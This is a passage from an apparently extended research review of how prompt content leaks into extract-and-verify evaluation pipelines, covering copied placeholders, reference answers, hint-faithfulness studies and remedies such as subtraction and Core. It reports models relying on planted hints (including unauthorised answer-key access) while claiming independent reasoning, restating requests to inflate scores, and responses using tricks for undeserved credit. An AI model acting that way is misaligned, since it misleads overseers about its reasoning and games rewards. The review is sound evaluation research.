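Requiring claims to stand alone also encourages extractors to repeat the prompt. When Xu and colleagues generated claims for their training data, only 61.8% passed the standalone test at first, while more than 90% passed each of the other tests. They regenerated and filtered the failures until they had enough good samples, then trained a smaller model on those. Such training rewards an extractor for filling in what the answer leaves out, and the easiest place to find that is the question. Claimify also reads the question, but it marks what it adds with square brackets.

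The output format can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues' format for claim extraction puts a field for the question before the list of claims, so the extractor normally writes out the question just before listing the claims. This is fairly harmless in their main dataset, because each question only asks what the model knows about a named entity and contains almost nothing to copy. It would matter more for the pasted news story.

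Their instruction to "prefer recall over precision" also favours listing an item when the extractor can't tell whether it comes from the answer or the question. All of these designs make it easier to list items that only repeat the prompt, but that doesn't show that the error happens often.

### When the extractor copies from its own instructions

Besides the task prompt, the judge prompt usually contains other text, such as instructions, examples or reference answers, and the extractor can copy from that too. *Stan* (Furst and Venkateshwaran, 2026) reports an unusually clear case. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was given transcripts of 35 thermodynamics lectures and asked to list the moments when students seemed confused, with a time for each. The judge prompt showed the time format as "H:MM:SS", and in all 35 lectures the model returned that placeholder as the time of every entry.

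The copied placeholder was easy to spot. Furst and Venkateshwaran replaced the placeholder in the prompt with a realistic example, "0:15:42", told the model not to use placeholder text, and report that this solved the problem. But a copied realistic example is much harder to recognise. In the part of the new output they print for a lecture on entropy, one of the four moments of confusion has the time 0:15:42. They may have taken their example from that lecture. If they didn't, the model was probably still copying, since a match to the exact second would be an unlikely coincidence.

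In the same project, the model received only about the first 15% of each transcript under the software's default settings. It gave no warning and still returned plausible lists, some with invented exam problems. Cut-off or empty source texts probably also make copying from the prompt more likely, because they leave the extractor little else to work from.

Examples copied from the judge prompt can inflate the count of new items. Suppose the judge prompt for the workshop pipeline gives "The venue is wheelchair accessible" as an example, and the extractor puts that on its list. The task prompt doesn't mention accessibility, so the item counts as new, and the subject model gets credit for a constraint that the judge prompt's author made up.

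It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an extractor copied an item from its prompt or invented it. For the question about Judas, Xu and colleagues print a failed claim about the Latvian name for a place called the Convent Yard, but they don't explain where it came from. It may have come from one of the three worked examples in their claim generator's prompt, or the model may have made it up.

Reference answers are riskier than examples, because a copied reference answer is correct and therefore looks like a success. In *SAGE* (2026), a work on generating data for search agents, the judge extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a list of correct answers in the same prompt. If a response gives two candidate answers without a final choice, a judge that can see which one is right may extract that one. *ScalableRAG* (2026) uses two separate calls to the judge. The first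 contains the question and the response but no reference answer, and it returns "INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE" if the response gives no definite answer. The second call compares the extracted answer with the reference.

Telling a model not to use the answers may not be enough to stop it. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) describes a system in which a model sees the correct answers while it repeatedly rewrites the questions used to extract facts from documents. The prompt forbids putting answer-related information into the questions, but a separate checker found some in 42% to 55% of the rounds, depending on the dataset, and removed those questions. The rate may well be lower for an ordinary extractor, because this system rewrites its questions to recover more of the correct answers, and a leaked answer helps with that.

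### What given items do to the score

Let $g$ be the share of given items on a list, $r_g$ the share of those that the output satisfies, and $r_n$ the share of new items that it satisfies. Leaving derived items aside, the observed satisfaction rate is

$$R = g\,r_g + (1-g)\,r_n.$$

Subtracting $r_n$ from both sides gives the inflation, meaning how far the reported rate is above the rate for new items:

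$$R - r_n = g\,(r_g - r_n).$$

So the inflation is the share of given items times the gap between the rates at which the output satisfies given items and other items. It is zero if the list has no given items or if the two rates are equal.

Here are two invented models whose outputs satisfy all the given items:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Given items satisfied | 5 of 5 | 1 of 1 |
| New items satisfied | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
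| Reported satisfaction rate | 7 of 10 (70%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Rate for new items | 40% | 60% |
| Inflation | 30 points | 7 points |

Model A does slightly better on the reported rate, although Model B did much better with its own ideas. The counts are also misleading, because they make Model A appear to have found ten constraints and Model B six, but each found five.

All of Model A's lead comes from restating the request. If it had restated four conditions instead of five, the two models would have tied at 67%. If it had restated 20 and satisfied them all, it would have scored 22 out of 25, or 88%, while still satisfying only two of its own five ideas. If someone used the satisfaction rate as a training reward, a model could easily raise its score by restating the request.

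The most relevant evidence on how large the gap between $r_g$ and $r_n$ is in practice comes from Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, rotating them so that every requirement appeared equally often. This is a good design because it compares results for the same requirement when stated and unstated. When the prompt left a requirement out, the rate at which outputs satisfied it fell by 22.6% on average, and by up to 93.1%.

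The experiment tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old, and newer models may be better at guessing what people want. The unstated requirements also differ from the new items on an extractor's list, because there is no evidence that the models had thought of those requirements. A model that has just written "we need four small rooms" in its reasoning is presumably more likely to book four small rooms than one that never considered them. So the gap in an extract-and-verify pipeline could be smaller than this experiment suggests.

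The experiment also shows that outputs often satisfy unstated requirements. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for those that apply only under some condition, such as a warning about the weather. This suggests that items copied from a judge's example can also inflate the score, because they tend to be generic and an output may satisfy them by default.

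Given items can also lower the score. The same researchers found that performance on stated requirements could drop by 19% as more requirements were added to the prompt. A model with a very long request may therefore miss many given items while meeting easy conditions it set itself, such as giving the plan a title. In that case $r_g$ is below $r_n$, the inflation is negative, and a model that restates a difficult request scores lower than one that doesn't.

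### A precedent from search evaluation

Evaluators of search systems made a rule against counting known information more than 20 years ago. *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees) describes a test of 65 series of questions, with each series about one person, organisation or thing. The series on Franz Kafka covered where and when he was born, his ethnic background and the books he wrote. The last question in every series was "Other", meaning a request for interesting information that the user didn't know enough to ask about.

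Assessors scored the replies against lists of nuggets, as in 2003, but a new rule excluded any nugget that was part of an earlier question or an answer to one. A system that replied to "Other" with the title of one of Kafka's novels therefore got no credit for the title, however it worded the reply.

Repetition also had a small cost. A reply could use 100 characters for each nugget it matched, and its precision $P$ fell if it ran longer. With $R$ now standing for recall, the share of vital nuggets that the reply contained, the score was

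$$F = \frac{10PR}{9P + R}.$$

Suppose a series has four vital nuggets and a reply contains three of them in 300 characters. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75 and its score is 0.77. If it adds another 100 characters about Kafka's birthplace, its precision falls to 0.75, but its score falls only from 0.77 to 0.75, because the formula gives recall much more weight than precision. In effect, the rule removed the reward for repetition but penalised it only slightly. Voorhees and Dang's *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track* reports that the organisers kept the "Other" question the next year.

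This exclusion also covered items that no prompt had given. The systems had to find Kafka's birthplace themselves to answer the earlier question, but the assessors left it out because a user who had asked the earlier questions would already know it. A pipeline that studies long conversations could use the same rule to avoid crediting a model twice for something it worked out several turns ago. However, the TREC rule had no separate class for items that can be derived from known ones. Someone who knows that Kafka was born in Prague in 1883 can work out that he was born in Austria-Hungary, and the assessor had to decide whether that counted as new.

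## Does repeating the prompt show that a model found or used something?

A model that repeats part of its prompt has not found anything, but it may have used what it was told. Some research comes close to treating repetition as a sign of use. To learn whether people can trust written reasoning to reveal what influenced an answer, researchers put a hint in the task prompt, usually one that points to a wrong answer, and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. Any acknowledgement repeats the prompt to some degree, because the prompt contains the hint.

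Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If that answer is B, one hint says that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, and another says that the model itself chose B in an earlier conversation. A third says that the automated grader expects B, and a fourth says that B comes from unauthorised access to the answer key. The fifth puts B in a data tag labelled as the answer key, and the sixth adds no text but moves the hinted option to the top of the list.

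A case counts as influenced if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. This happened 10,276 times with the five written hints. The comparison is the best feature of the design because the changed answer is evidence that the model used the hint, whatever its reasoning mentions. However, a model that was nearly evenly split between two options might sometimes have switched without the hint.

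### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

A model's reasoning mentions a hint if it refers to the hint at all, and relies on the hint if it gives the hint as a reason for the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) gives an example of a mention without reliance. A model writes that the professor suggested B, then analyses some chemical properties and concludes, "I also arrive at B." The reasoning mentions the professor's suggestion but gives the chemistry as the reason for the answer.

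Whether this counts as acknowledgement depends on what the reader needs. Someone monitoring a model mostly needs a warning, and the mention provides one by showing that the professor's opinion was in the prompt and might have affected the answer. A mention is also fairly easy to check for. But the model gave a different answer without the professor's opinion, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. The stricter reading seems better for judging whether the reasoning is an honest account of where the answer came from.

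Neither reading can show from the text alone that the model used the information. Without the unhinted run for comparison, we couldn't rule out that the sentence about the chemistry was true. Similarly, in the earlier workshop example, reasoning that repeats "it ends by 17:00" doesn't show that the limit shaped the schedule, but a second run without the limit would provide some evidence.

Another of Young's examples uses the hint about an earlier conversation, which never took place. The model writes that it previously answered C, looks at the problem "fresh" and calculates C again. An extractor that lists "the model previously answered C" would be recording a false statement from the task prompt as if it were the model's memory.

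### Three classifiers, one set of cases

To see how much the definition matters, Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced cases:

- **Pattern matching.** A program looks for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and counts any match as an acknowledgement.
- **Pattern matching plus a panel.** The program runs first, and three language models vote on the cases where it found no match.
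- **A single judge.** Claude Sonnet 4 reads every case and decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

Pattern matching found acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases, the version with a panel in 82.6% and the single judge in 69.7%. The spread of 12.9 points is the difference between the last two, and it varies enormously by type of hint:

| What the hint cites | Cases | Patterns plus panel | Single judge | Difference |
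|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.4 points |
| The model's earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 33.1 points |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 9.0 points |
| The automated grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 2.9 points |
| A data tag with the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | −9.5 points |

For the professor hint, the two methods disagreed on 885 cases. In 883 of them, the patterns and panel found an acknowledgement and the single judge did not. One would expect this if models often mention the professor and then give their own argument.

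The data tag is the only hint on which the judge was more generous than the keyword method. Young's example is a model that chooses D because it seems "most consistent with the expected format". No keyword pattern matches, but the judge took "expected format" as an implicit reference to the tag. That seems like a stretch, since the phrase could easily refer to the format of the question. A judge can catch paraphrases that keywords miss, but because its prompt names the type of hint and the answer it points to, it may also see the hint in vague wording that doesn't refer to it.

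Young attributes the disagreement to the difference between mention and reliance, which probably explains most of it, but not all. According to *Lie to Me*, the three panel models received the same question about reliance as the single judge, although they saw at most 4,000 characters of reasoning, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between judges. The number of cases the panel added is hard to determine because the published figures for pattern matching are inconsistent. The pattern-matching rates for the five hints imply an overall rate of about 82%, not the published 74.4%. The 12.9-point spread doesn't depend on that overall rate.

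The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 with the patterns and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with the single judge, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. These cases have no human labels, so nobody can say which classifier is more accurate. Young recommends reporting the range of results.

The same caution applies to comparisons between studies. According to Young, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Young found 74.8% with the single judge and 94.8% with the patterns and panel. The classifier explains only part of the gap, because Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed between the studies.

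### Keywords that match a restated question

A looser test makes it even easier to mistake repetition for acknowledgement. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords linked to each hint, and counted a single keyword as an acknowledgement. In a slightly different set of 10,506 cases, about 88% of the reasoning texts contained a keyword, but only about 33% of the answers did. In 55.4% of cases, keywords appeared only in the reasoning. Young concludes that answers often leave out influences that the reasoning reveals.

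Some of the cases Young read in detail support this. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that the facts favoured A, noted that "the answer key says C" and chose C. Its final answer was just the letter, so someone who saw only that answer couldn't tell why the model chose it.

The 55.4% figure is much weaker evidence, because reasoning that opens by restating the task will contain the keyword "professor" before the model has done anything with the hint. One trace that Young prints, from GPT-OSS-120B, opens with "The user says" and then repeats the hint almost word for word. The trace later relies on the hint ("So we should answer B"), but the keyword test would have counted it for the opening sentence alone.

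The keywords also include "consistent" and "source", which could appear in reasoning for many other reasons. The reasoning texts typically run to thousands of tokens, while many answers are a single letter, which can't contain a keyword. The gap therefore partly reflects differences in length and the habit of restating questions. Young discusses the opposite risk, that keywords miss paraphrased acknowledgements, but the net effect of these errors is unknown.

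### Repeating a hint in order to reject it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a model can repeat a hint word for word while reasoning independently, or restate it to reject it. They therefore told their judge, the small open model gpt-oss-20b, to count only reasoning in which the model explicitly says the hint influenced its answer.

The judge matched human annotations on 80% of 100 cases, which sounds respectable. But only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Those rates imply roughly these counts:

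| | Human found an acknowledgement | Human found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found an acknowledgement | 5 | 9 |
| Judge found none | 11 | 75 |

About 16 of the 100 cases were real acknowledgements, so a judge that always answered "no" would have matched the humans 84% of the time. GPT-4o matched them 87% of the time. It did better than gpt-oss-20b mostly because it made one false report rather than nine, but it still missed 12 of the 16 real acknowledgements. These judges could not reliably apply a strict definition of acknowledgement, though that definition may be the right one.

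Missed acknowledgements make models look less open than they are. Zaman and Srivastava reran two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and the overall trends remained.

False reports could matter more for their estimate of the chance that at least one of many sampled responses to a question would acknowledge the hint. For the professor hint, this chance came close to 90% with 16 samples from gemma-3-4b-it. They take the rise as a sign that a single piece of reasoning is often incomplete, not dishonest. But the judge wrongly reported an acknowledgement in about 11% of the cases without one. If such errors were independent, 16 samples with no real acknowledgement would still produce at least one report about 84% of the time. Errors on the same question are probably correlated, and for most models the chance barely rose with more samples for the two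 other hints, so the judge can't have been making errors at that rate everywhere. But a judge probably makes this mistake most often when the reasoning mentions a hint without relying on it, and the professor hint makes such mentions likely.

### Using a hint without mentioning it

The reverse also happens. Reasoning that never mentions a hint can still carry its effect. Zaman and Srivastava tested this by swapping pieces of reasoning. Let $x$ be a question without a hint, $c$ the reasoning a model writes for it, and $c_h$ the reasoning the same model writes when the question includes a hint. They selected cases where $c_h$ does not mention the hint, gave the model the unhinted question with each piece of reasoning in turn, and measured the probability $p$ of the hinted answer. The hint's indirect effect, meaning the part that passes through the reasoning, is the average of

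$$p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

For the professor hint, this was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning pushed the model toward the professor's answer even when neither the question nor the reasoning mentioned a professor. In one example, a model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must remain unobstructed, which helped it justify the hinted answer. However, the effect was negative for the larger Qwen3-32B when the hint was in a data tag.

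This shows that the reasoning affects the answer, but not that it accurately explains the answer. If a hint leads a model to write a bad argument for B, that argument will make the model more likely to answer B. An extraction pipeline that lists the hints a model mentions can include hints the model never used and miss hints that changed its answer.

### Describing activations or reading back the prompt?

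A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Some methods feed these numbers into a second model, which answers questions about them. Its answers could reveal things about the first model that aren't in that model's prompt or output. But activations also encode the prompt, so an impressive answer may only repeat information from the prompt.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two of these methods. Patchscopes gives the second model the activations for one input token. LIT gives it the activations for every token and trains it to answer questions about them. Earlier work had tested both methods on simple facts. For example, the subject model processes a text about the United States, and the second model has to name the country's currency from the activations. If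 the second model answers "dollar", it seems to have read a fact that the subject model retrieved.

The researchers added an input-only baseline. They gave the second model the original text and the question, but no activations. If it still answers correctly, then answering correctly doesn't require access to the subject model's internals. These are the average scores over six kinds of fact, with the same model in both roles:

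| What the second model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All activations (LIT) | 64% | 61% |
| One token's activations (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| Only the input text | 64% | 68% |

Neither method beat the baseline on average, so a high score on this test is not evidence of access to anything beyond the prompt. The activations may still help in some cases, since LIT did somewhat better on a few kinds of fact, such as the positions that athletes play.

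Li and colleagues then checked whether the prompt could be recovered from the activations. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction. With activations from every token, this roughly matched LIT on most kinds of fact. It scored 82% on currencies, compared with 79% for LIT, but only 76% on athletes' sports, compared with 84%. A method could therefore do well by recovering the prompt and adding facts the answering model had learned in training.

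To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained only the subject model on their biographies. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. In another version, the researchers used realistic attributes but shuffled them among the people, so that a person's name no longer suggested a likely country or favourite food. The second model's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones that the subject model had learned. When the researchers instead trained only the second model on the invented people, the methods scored between 12% and 50%, although the activations came from a subject model that had not been trained on those people.

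Another possible explanation for the first result is that the subject model knew facts such as someone's favourite drink, but its activations didn't contain them when the researchers read them. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations, but it scored only 18% to 38% on an easier version with at most ten possible values per attribute, so it isn't clear how much information was there to read. The reversed experiment is more convincing because the second model gave facts that the subject model could not have supplied, though some of its correct answers may have been guesses.

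These results cover only two methods, tested mostly on models with 8 billion parameters, and larger models or better training might do better. Li and colleagues still consider the general approach promising. They suggest testing it on questions that the subject model and the second model answer differently when given the same input. If the activations move the second model toward the subject model's answer, the prompt alone can't explain the shift.

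### When a program takes the prompt for the answer

Ordinary code can make this kind of mistake too. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* scores its benchmark with programs, which avoid a judge's errors of interpretation but still have to find the answer before checking it.

An audit of an earlier version of the benchmark found 5,733 reported failures with questionable verdicts. In 3,721 of them, the model had added a note about a rule, and the note broke that rule. For example, a model told to avoid the letter "j" would write an essay without it and then add, "Note: I avoided the letter 'j'." Such notes accounted for 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on the forbidden-letter rule.

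The proposed fix was to have models put their final text between a pair of answer tags and to score only the text inside. But some models quoted the instruction about the tags, including the tags themselves, before giving their answer. The program took the first tag as the start of the answer, so it scored the quotation. This error affected at least 7,581 scored rows across all the constraints.

A review of at most 180 cases uncovered the error, which affected thousands of rows. Claude Opus 4.6 examined failed checks in nine passes, each covering a different group of constraints and 10 to 20 near misses (failed responses with a partial-credit score of at least 0.80). It read each response, reached its own verdict and compared this with the program's. A human then checked every disagreement. The corrected program uses the last opening tag instead of the first, and the benchmark's final results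 come from rescored responses.

It isn't clear how many verdicts the error changed. A quotation may fail a rule about word count but pass one that forbids digits, and a review of failures alone would miss false passes. The fix also depends on models using the tags, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did in only 47% of its responses. When a response has no tags, the program scores all of it. The benchmark's breakdown of 5,267 failures on the forbidden-letter rule still includes 210 in which the model broke the rule by restating it.

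## How can prompt content be kept out of the count?

Prompt content gets onto a list in three ways: the subject model restates the request, the extractor borrows from the task prompt, or the extractor copies from the rest of its judge prompt. Most remedies stop only one or two of these, and each has a cost:

| Remedy | Stops restating by the subject model? | Stops borrowing from the task prompt? | Stops copying from the judge prompt? | Main cost |
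|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the task prompt's items | Yes | Yes | No | Can delete items the model worked out |
| Tell the extractor not to restate | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Can suppress genuine items |
| Hide the task prompt from the extractor | No | Yes | No | Some references become unclear |
| Hide reference answers from the extractor | No | No | Only for those answers | A separate step has to compare the answers |
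| Require quotations | No | Mostly | Mostly | Rejects some correct items |

### Subtracting the task prompt

Subtraction leaves the extractor alone and cleans up its list afterwards:

1. Extract the items in the task prompt alone. Call this list $G$.
2. Extract the items in the source text. Call this list $L$.
3. For each item $i$ in $L$, have a judge decide whether the items in $G$, taken together, state or imply it.
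4. Remove the item if they do.

What remains is

$$N = \{\, i \in L : G \not\Rightarrow i \,\}.$$

For the workshop, $G$ contains the five conditions in the request, and $L$ is the list of nine items from the model's reasoning:

| Item in $L$ | Does the request state or imply it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5. One day, 40 people, under 6,000 euros, vegetarian lunch, ends by 17:00 | States it | Removed |
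| 6. Under 150 euros per person | Implies it | Removed |
| 7. Starts no earlier than 9:30 | No | Kept |
| 8. Four small rooms | No | Kept |
| 9. 600 euros in reserve | No | Kept |

The plan satisfies only one of the three remaining items, so its score falls from 78% to 33%.

Removing item 6 is right if the study counts only new items, but wrong if the study also credits a model for what it works out, because item 6 is the only derived item on the list. Labeling items is safer than deleting them. The judge can mark an item as given if it matches a single entry in $G$, and as derived if reaching it takes a calculation, several entries or outside knowledge. People can then decide which classes to count without rerunning the pipeline.

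The judge also has to test the implication in the right direction. A vegan lunch is vegetarian, but a request for a vegetarian lunch doesn't imply a vegan one, so "lunch is vegan" should stay on the list. Similarity scores can't make this distinction, because the similarity of "vegan" to "vegetarian" is the same in both directions. They are a sensible way to remove near-duplicates, however. Yang and colleagues used them for that when collecting requirements for their experiment on what prompts leave unstated, turning each requirement into a vector of numbers and dropping it if its cosine similarity to an existing one was above 0.9.

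Subtraction has to be very accurate when the request is long. The invented model from earlier restated 20 conditions and satisfied them all, but satisfied only two of its own five ideas. Its reported satisfaction rate was 88%, while the rate for its own ideas was 40%. If the judge recognises 90% of the restated conditions, two of them stay on the list and the rate becomes four out of seven, or 57%, which is much better than 88% but still well above 40%. Step 1 can cause the same problem, because a condition missing from $G$ will look like the model's own idea. Letting the judge read the full task prompt alongside $G$ should help.

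*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi et al., 2026) already does something like step 1, though for a different purpose. Its system translates a model's reasoning into a structured form that programs can partly check. First, a language model reads only the problem statement and lists its facts, assumptions, constraints and goal, because a model that also saw the reasoning might leave out a constraint that the reasoning breaks. A second call combines this list with any assumptions and constraints that the reasoning adds. Its prompt tells the model to keep the original ID numbers for entries from the problem and give additions new ones. If the model does this correctly, the numbering shows what the reasoning added.

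Zhong and colleagues compared using a separate first step with making a single call that reads everything at once. On robot-planning problems, the two-step version succeeded 94.7% of the time and the single call 88.4%. On 30 competition maths problems, their scores differed by one problem, and on questions about family relationships the single call did slightly better (70.7% against 69.3%). These figures are for final answers after up to five rounds of repair, so they are only indirect evidence that extracting from the problem alone gives a better list.

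Their extraction prompt would probably remove too much if used for subtraction. It tells the model to "extract EVERYTHING", including implicit assumptions, because checking requires them. For the workshop, the list might include the assumption that people need time to travel, and the judge might then treat the 9:30 start as implied by the request. For subtraction, the first step should list only what the prompt states and leave implications to step 3.

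Another way to find derived items is to trace each item back to its premises. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people find errors in long reasoning. For each step that contains a checkable claim, a language model names the earlier steps that step relies on, with the question counted as step 0. In the workshop example, the limit of 150 euros per person would lead back only to step 0, so it is derived. The 9:30 start also relies on the assumption that some people will come by train, which isn't in the request, so it is new. Chen and colleagues took this way of finding premises from earlier work and cite a recall of 90% for it, but a missed premise could make a new item look derived.

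The same tool labels each step by its function, and one label, "problem_setup", covers sentences that rephrase the question. A pipeline could drop those sentences before extracting anything. This would take little compute, but it would also remove anything else those sentences contain, such as the remark that the 17:00 finish will be the hardest condition to meet. A step can have several labels, so a pipeline could drop only the steps whose sole label is "problem_setup".

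### Telling the extractor not to restate

Keeping repeated items off the list in the first place would be simpler, and some recent prompts are written to do this. Chen and colleagues' prompt for translating reasoning steps into formal logic includes the instruction "Do not repeat the original problem constraints". Yang and colleagues told the model in one prompt never to generate requirements similar to the existing ones, and in another that new requirements should not overlap with them.

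Nobody seems to have measured how well these instructions work, which would require running the same prompt with and without them. Along with the instructions, Yang and colleagues used the similarity filter and had people choose the important requirements. They report that between 38 and 40 requirements per task remained after the filter, but not how many it removed, so we can't tell how often the models ignored the instruction.

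At least one near-repeat survived the instruction, the filter and the human review. The original travel prompt already told the model to ask users for details such as their interests and dietary restrictions. The final list includes that requirement and also one that the output should "provide follow-up questions to solicit user preferences" if the user hasn't given any. The second adds a condition, so it isn't quite a duplicate, but a response that meets the first will usually meet the second. This single example doesn't show how common such repeats are.

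These instructions could also make an extractor leave out too much. An extractor told not to repeat the budget might also skip the 600-euro reserve. Similarly, when Barali and Paudel told models that short lists were fine, the models padded less but missed more true items. Wrongly omitting an item is worse than repeating one, because someone can still remove a repeated item from the list.

Chen and colleagues' prompt also has separate fields for constraints from the question and additional statements from the reasoning, and this separation may help more than the prohibition. An extractor with a field for repeated content should be less likely to mix it with the rest. A workshop extractor could likewise have one field for conditions that the reasoning restates and another for those it adds. This would need testing, since the model could easily put items in the wrong field.

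### Crediting only informative claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out a related problem in *CORE*: FActScore rewards any true claim, however trivial. A biography that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times gets a perfect score. Their method, Core, filters the extracted claims before verification, keeping only those that are informative and don't repeat each other.

Let $x_i$ be 1 if Core keeps claim $i$ and 0 if not, and let $w_i$ be the claim's weight. Core chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight:

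$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ if claim } i \text{ implies claim } j \text{ or the reverse.}$$

Under this condition, Core can keep only one of two claims if either implies the other. Another condition guards against claims that the extractor made up by requiring a chosen share of the kept claims to follow from the passage.

The weight measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only trivial facts:

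$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H} \left[-\log p(c \mid h)\right].$$

Here $H$ is a list of statements that hold for almost anyone with a biography, such as "X is a person", "X breathes" and "somebody knows X". A small language model estimates $p(c \mid h)$, the probability that claim $c$ is true if $h$ is. A claim with a probability of 99% gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 2% gets about 3.9. Core then subtracts a small constant from every weight. This makes the weight of "Biden is a human" negative, so Core drops that claim. The weights only decide which claims stay, and the final score is still the share of those claims that have support.

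To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained models to write bad biographies, some full of trivial facts and others repeating one easy fact in different words. These are the scores for Mistral 7B:

| Type of biography | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Both kinds of bad biography scored far above the ordinary ones without Core and below them with it. The effect was even larger for GPT-2, a very weak model, whose trivial biographies scored 82.2% without Core and 0.7% with it.

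In another experiment, the researchers changed some true facts in good biographies into false ones and then added trivial sentences. With fewer than ten added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on plain FActScore, but they never did with Core.

Core can also lower the scores of ordinary answers, which fell from 83.4% to 71.3% on medical questions scored with SAFE. Perhaps those answers contained many trivial or repeated claims, or perhaps Core discarded useful ones. The experiments can't show which, because they compare scores, not human labels for individual claims.

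In the workshop example, Core would solve only part of the problem. If the list contained both "ends by 17:00" and "finishes before evening", Core would keep only one, because the first implies the second. But it would not remove "ends by 17:00" as trivial, even though the model copied it from the request, because most events don't have to end by then and the condition is therefore informative about the workshop.

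Core could be extended by putting the task prompt's statements in $H$, though apparently no one has tested this. Items that repeat the request would then get a weight near zero. However, the formula considers each statement in $H$ separately, and the limit of 150 euros per person follows only from the budget and the number of people together. Core would therefore probably keep this item, which is correct only if the study credits derived items.

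Later pipelines can handle repetition more simply. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tells the models that write its scoring criteria not to double-count. Another model call merges several drafts, removes duplicates and keeps only the criteria that most drafts include. This needs no optimisation, but it depends on the models following the instructions.

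### Hiding the target from the extractor

Yu and colleagues also provide the best evidence on what happens when an extractor can see things it shouldn't copy. Their method, RLR3, trains models to answer questions about images, using a rubric for each question. For criteria with an exact answer, such as a time or the text of a label, an extractor finds the value in the response and a program compares it with the target. Other criteria go to a judge that reads a reference answer and gives no, half or full credit.

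The extractor never sees the target, so it has to find the value in the response. Yu and colleagues also set two rules for the model that writes the criteria. It must not put the answer in the text of a criterion, because the extractor can read that text. And it must not ask the extractor to report a judgement as a value, such as "true" if the response correctly describes a man's hat and where he is standing, because the program would then be checking only the extractor's opinion.

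One of their examples shows a diagram of a power plant and asks which component uses coal and water to make steam. The correct answer is "Boiler". The response described "the main heat exchange vessel of the system" at length but never named it, and added that the exact label depends on the diagram. The extractor returned an empty value, so the program gave no credit. A judge without the program gave full credit because the description matched what a boiler does.

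For a larger test, Yu and colleagues took 1,000 ordinary responses and constructed 1,000 flawed ones, 250 of each of four types. Some discussed the question without giving a final answer, some were off topic, some gave a plausible wrong answer, and some used tricks designed to earn undeserved credit. A flawed response could still meet some of its criteria, so the false positives are cases where the pipeline gave credit that the response had not earned:

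| Setting | Accuracy on ordinary responses | False positives: no final answer | Off topic | Plausible but wrong | Tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and targets hidden | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image shown | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Targets shown | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Showing the targets raised false positives from 11.5% to 15.7% on responses without a final answer, and from 18.0% to 22.4% on the tricks. Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed, probably because they usually contain a clear answer, and copying a correct target gives the same result as finding a correct answer. Testing the pipeline only on ordinary responses would therefore miss the harm.

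The targets may not have caused the whole increase. Yu and colleagues call this setting "unlimited exposure", which suggests that the model could see the image too. If so, the rate on responses without a final answer is better compared with the 14.1% for the image alone, and the targets added only 1.6 points. With 250 responses of each type, a difference that small could be chance. Still, the breakdown by type of criterion fits the copying explanation. False positives rose from 10.5% to 15.9% on criteria with an exact answer, where the targets had been hidden before, but only from 13.9% to 15.4% on the others, where the judge could always see the reference answer.

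Hiding the targets also leaves most of the problem unsolved, since 11.5% of the results on responses without a final answer were still false positives. Such responses can mention the correct answer several times in their analysis, and an extractor may pick it up even though it is never given as the final answer. But Yu and colleagues argue that even modest differences matter in training, because a model that finds a way to get undeserved credit is repeatedly rewarded for using it.

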